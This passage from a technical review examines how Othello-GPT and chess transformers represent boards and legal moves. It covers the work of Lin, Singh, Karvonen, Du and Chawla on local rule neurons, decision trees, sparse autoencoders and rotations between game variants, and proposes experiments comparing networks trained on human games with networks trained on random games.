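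Lin and colleagues think that the network computes the board by adding up many independent rules, each of which covers a few squares and is usually but not always right. Their main example is a neuron in the second layer. In standard notation, its rule is that if a player has just taken e1, and e2 and e3 are not empty, then e2, e3 and e4 are "theirs", meaning they belong to the player who just moved. The rule has no condition on e4 because e4 is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty.

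Suppose White has just played e1. The rule then marks the three squares as white:

| e2, e3, e4 before the move | e2, e3, e4 after the move | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| black, black, white | white, white, white | right on all three |
| white, black, white | white, black, white | wrong on e3 |
| black, black, black, no white disc closing the line | black, black, black | wrong on all three |
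| empty, black, white | empty, black, white | rule doesn't apply |

In the last three rows, e1 must be legal because of some other line. The rule never checks whether a white disc closes the line, although the flip depends on it.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note that accompanies the post, examines this neuron in 50 games. The neuron did not fire in the six games where e2 or e3 was empty when a player took e1, and it fired in all the others. In seven of those others, at least one of the discs on e2 and e3 belonged to the player about to move, so the neuron pushed the internal board in the wrong direction, but the network had the right colours by the fifth layer at the latest. The note also traces the check on e2 to three heads in the first layer, which carry the information that e2 has been played, and to another neuron, which suppresses the rule if it hasn't.

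The rule is a small part of the computation. In the position that led to its discovery, it accounts for 20 to 25% of the change in the network's reading of e3 between the first two layers. Other parts of the network may be less local. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, defines rules that do include the closing disc, each specifying a number of discs to flip in one direction followed by a disc of the other player. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a position in which attention heads combine the board from earlier moves with the latest flip, but it does not claim to explain the network in general.

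If the network relies mostly on local rules, the shortage of human games looks more serious. A player can take e1 only once per game, so each game gives at most one example for a rule about e1. If a particular arrangement around e1 occurs in one game out of a thousand, the human-game copy had about 112 examples of it and the random-game copy had 20,000. By contrast, a network could learn a general method for working out flips from all 60 moves of every game. This is an inference from the random-game copy, and nobody has checked whether the human-game copy has the same rules with more errors, or fewer rules.

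### From discs to legal moves

Lin and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect legal moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons devoted to a single move covered 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 score above 99%. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so several neurons probably support each move.

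Switching off a pattern neuron in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons lower the probabilities of legal moves so that all of them end up about equally likely, as they are in random play. The two copies should compute different things here, since a model of human games has to make some legal moves much more likely than others.

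A commenter under the post objected to the contrast between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm. A short program for finding legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks. If a network does all these checks at the same time, they can look unrelated even though a short description generates them all. The e1 rule suggests that the network's rules don't always follow such a description, because Lin and colleagues found that it doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. They call their work an interim report and don't rule out that the network also contains a more general method.

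The network doesn't always need the whole board either. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which a probe got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board was, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But interventions on the network's representation of the board still worked in 1,000 endgame positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board alongside shortcuts. If chess models do the same, this could explain part of Balogh and Jelasity's evidence against a causal role for the boards that their probes read.

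### Describing neurons automatically

Finding rules by hand is slow. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether e2 is empty or whether the latest move flipped the disc there. A path that ends in a high activation can be written as a readable rule.

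In the sixth layer (layer 5 in the paper, which counts from 0), the trees reached an r² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed these neurons instead, accuracy fell sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute. The other 55% of neurons in the sixth layer may follow rules that need more than four questions, or no such rule.

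Singh and colleagues ran a more specific test of whether the rules identify the right lines. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then measured the move's probability in positions where only that pattern held and in positions where only the other pattern held.

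| Effect on the move | All squares, matching pattern | All squares, other pattern | 48 outer squares, matching pattern | 48 outer squares, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its former value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its former value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The abstract reports a 5- to 10-fold difference. By the strictest measure, the difference is about 4-fold for all 60 squares and 10-fold for the 48 outside the central 4 by 4 area. The average fall in probability differs by a factor of only about two. The neurons respond to particular lines, but in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without these neurons, so other parts of the network must also support it.

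Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network stores the board twice. They removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, which was right only 33% of the time. They concluded that the network has a single representation of the board. However, a probe with no information could reach about 47% by always answering "empty", so something probably went wrong with the new probe unless the test weighted the three classes equally.

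### Features found without labels

Probes and decision trees find only what researchers ask about. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Jiao and colleagues used to split up Maia-2's activations, learns to rewrite each activation vector as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where the directions d stay fixed and only a few of the amounts f are above zero at a time. It trains without labels, so researchers work out afterwards what each direction, or feature, stands for.

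In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 of these autoencoders on a chess network and as many on an Othello network, using activations from the sixth layer. They scored each autoencoder on coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detects each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3, and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they kept the features that are at least 95% precise for some fact and measured how well these features together recover the pieces on the board.

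| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The Othello network, trained on 20 million random games, has a higher reconstruction score than the chess network, trained on 16 million human games. This doesn't show that random games help, because the game and the notation differ too. The chess score also covers 768 possible facts (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), while the Othello score covers 128, and even the untrained networks score differently.

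In both games, the interpretable features usually represent the board from the point of view of the player to move. This is further evidence that relative encoding doesn't depend on random training data.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for strategic features only in chess, because their Othello network had learned from random moves. They found, for instance, a feature that detects a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and another for moves that answer a check by creating a pin. Without a chess network trained on random play, it is hard to tell which of these features come from training on purposeful games. Even a network that predicts random legal moves has to take pins into account, because a piece pinned against its king often can't legally move.

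In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an Othello network on random games and applied sparse autoencoders to every layer. In the first layer, the features that best identified disc colours were concentrated on corners and edges. In the second and fourth layers, they also covered the centre, where discs flip often. Some features in the second to fourth layers also matched "stable" discs, which no later move can flip. Good players value stable discs, but this network had never been trained on games by players trying to win.

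Du and colleagues caution that the stability features varied between two training runs and may detect corners and edges rather than stability. The second possibility is more likely because they label an edge disc stable if it is next to a stable disc, apparently without checking the colours. For example, if White holds a1, Black holds b1 and c1 is empty, b1 would be labelled stable even though White can flip it by playing c1. The labels therefore partly measure closeness to an occupied corner. Researchers who found similar features in the human-game copy would need to compare them with the random-game copy before calling them strategic.

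### Several sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) examined how a network represents the board when its training games follow different rules. They trained networks the size of Othello-GPT on random games from ordinary Othello, from one of three variants, or from an equal mix of two games. In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and players may move next to any of their own discs. Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares shuffled.

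In the mixed networks, Chawla and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each game and compared the directions that the probes had learned. They then looked for the rotation that best turns one set of directions A into the other set B:

R* = argmin ‖RA − B‖, where RᵀR = I

The condition on R means that it can turn the directions but can't stretch them or change the angles between them.

| Directions compared | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
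|---|---|---|
| Othello and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | slightly higher |
| Othello and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Othello and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

Random directions reach 0.68 because a rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to partly align 192 random vectors. The values for the real games are well above this. Probe directions from one game also changed the internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions, so Othello and its two rule variants share much of one internal board. By contrast, the network stores the Othello and Iago boards in almost unrelated directions, but arranges them in the same way.

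To test this arrangement, the researchers fitted one rotation to activations from all layers. They gave the network a game of Othello, rotated the activations at one layer, and scored its predictions against the corresponding moves in Iago:

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P contains the correct probabilities, Q contains the network's, and U gives every move the same probability. D is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for giving every move the same probability. The score was −2.9 without the rotation. With the rotation, it was close to 1 at every layer except the last.

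The mixed networks also show that the board a network represents depends on which games are common in training. A list of moves can be legal in both Othello and DelFlank but lead to different boards. After about 12 moves, fewer than one such list would be expected in 20 million random DelFlank games. On these lists, the probe for the Othello board was about 99% accurate and the probe for the DelFlank board only 67%, although the DelFlank probe was accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. A network can therefore represent the board well in typical games and badly in legal but unusual ones. The human-game copy may do the same when given random moves, though in the mixed networks the competing rules also play a part.

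### What is known about the human-game copy

The table lists the games that trained each network.

| Research | Game | Training games |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Othello | random |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Othello | random |
| Lin and colleagues | Othello | random |
| Singh and colleagues | Othello | random |
| Du and colleagues | Othello | random |
| Chawla and colleagues | Othello and variants | random |
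| Karvonen and colleagues | Othello | random |
| Karvonen and colleagues | chess | human |

A search found no circuit analyses of the Othello model trained on human games. Its attention heads may separate "my" moves from "your" moves, and it may contain the e1 rule, but both are guesses based on a network trained on a different set of games.

A network trained on games played to win can learn computations that would not help with randomly played games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network represents good future moves and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions. But Leela receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct it from the moves.

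The method from *MetaOthello* could help to answer this, although Chawla and colleagues compared games only within single networks and trained each network once. One would run both copies of Othello-GPT on the same games, fit a rotation from one copy's activations to the other's, and test it on new games. One could then rotate the relative probe from the random-game copy and use it to read the board from the human-game copy. If it did about as well as a new probe trained on the human-game copy, the two networks would store the board in the same form, and the remaining errors would come from how well each network fills it in. If only the new probe worked, the two networks would store the board in different forms.

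The comparison would need baselines, since two networks trained on the same random games from different starting weights may not match perfectly either. A third network, trained on only 112,400 random games, would show how much of any mismatch comes from the number of games. Fitting the rotation to the board directions would also be better than fitting it to whole activation vectors, because the network trained on human games may store information about the players that the other network lacks.

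Even a perfect match would show only that the two boards have the same form, since different circuits can produce the same representation. To compare the computations, one could fit Singh and colleagues' decision trees to the copy trained on human games and count the rules for each square. If the rules are hidden because people avoid bad moves, there should be fewer or less accurate rules for squares such as b2, which people avoid, than for the corners. If the copy had too few games, the rules should be worse for every square, and also in a network trained on equally few random games.
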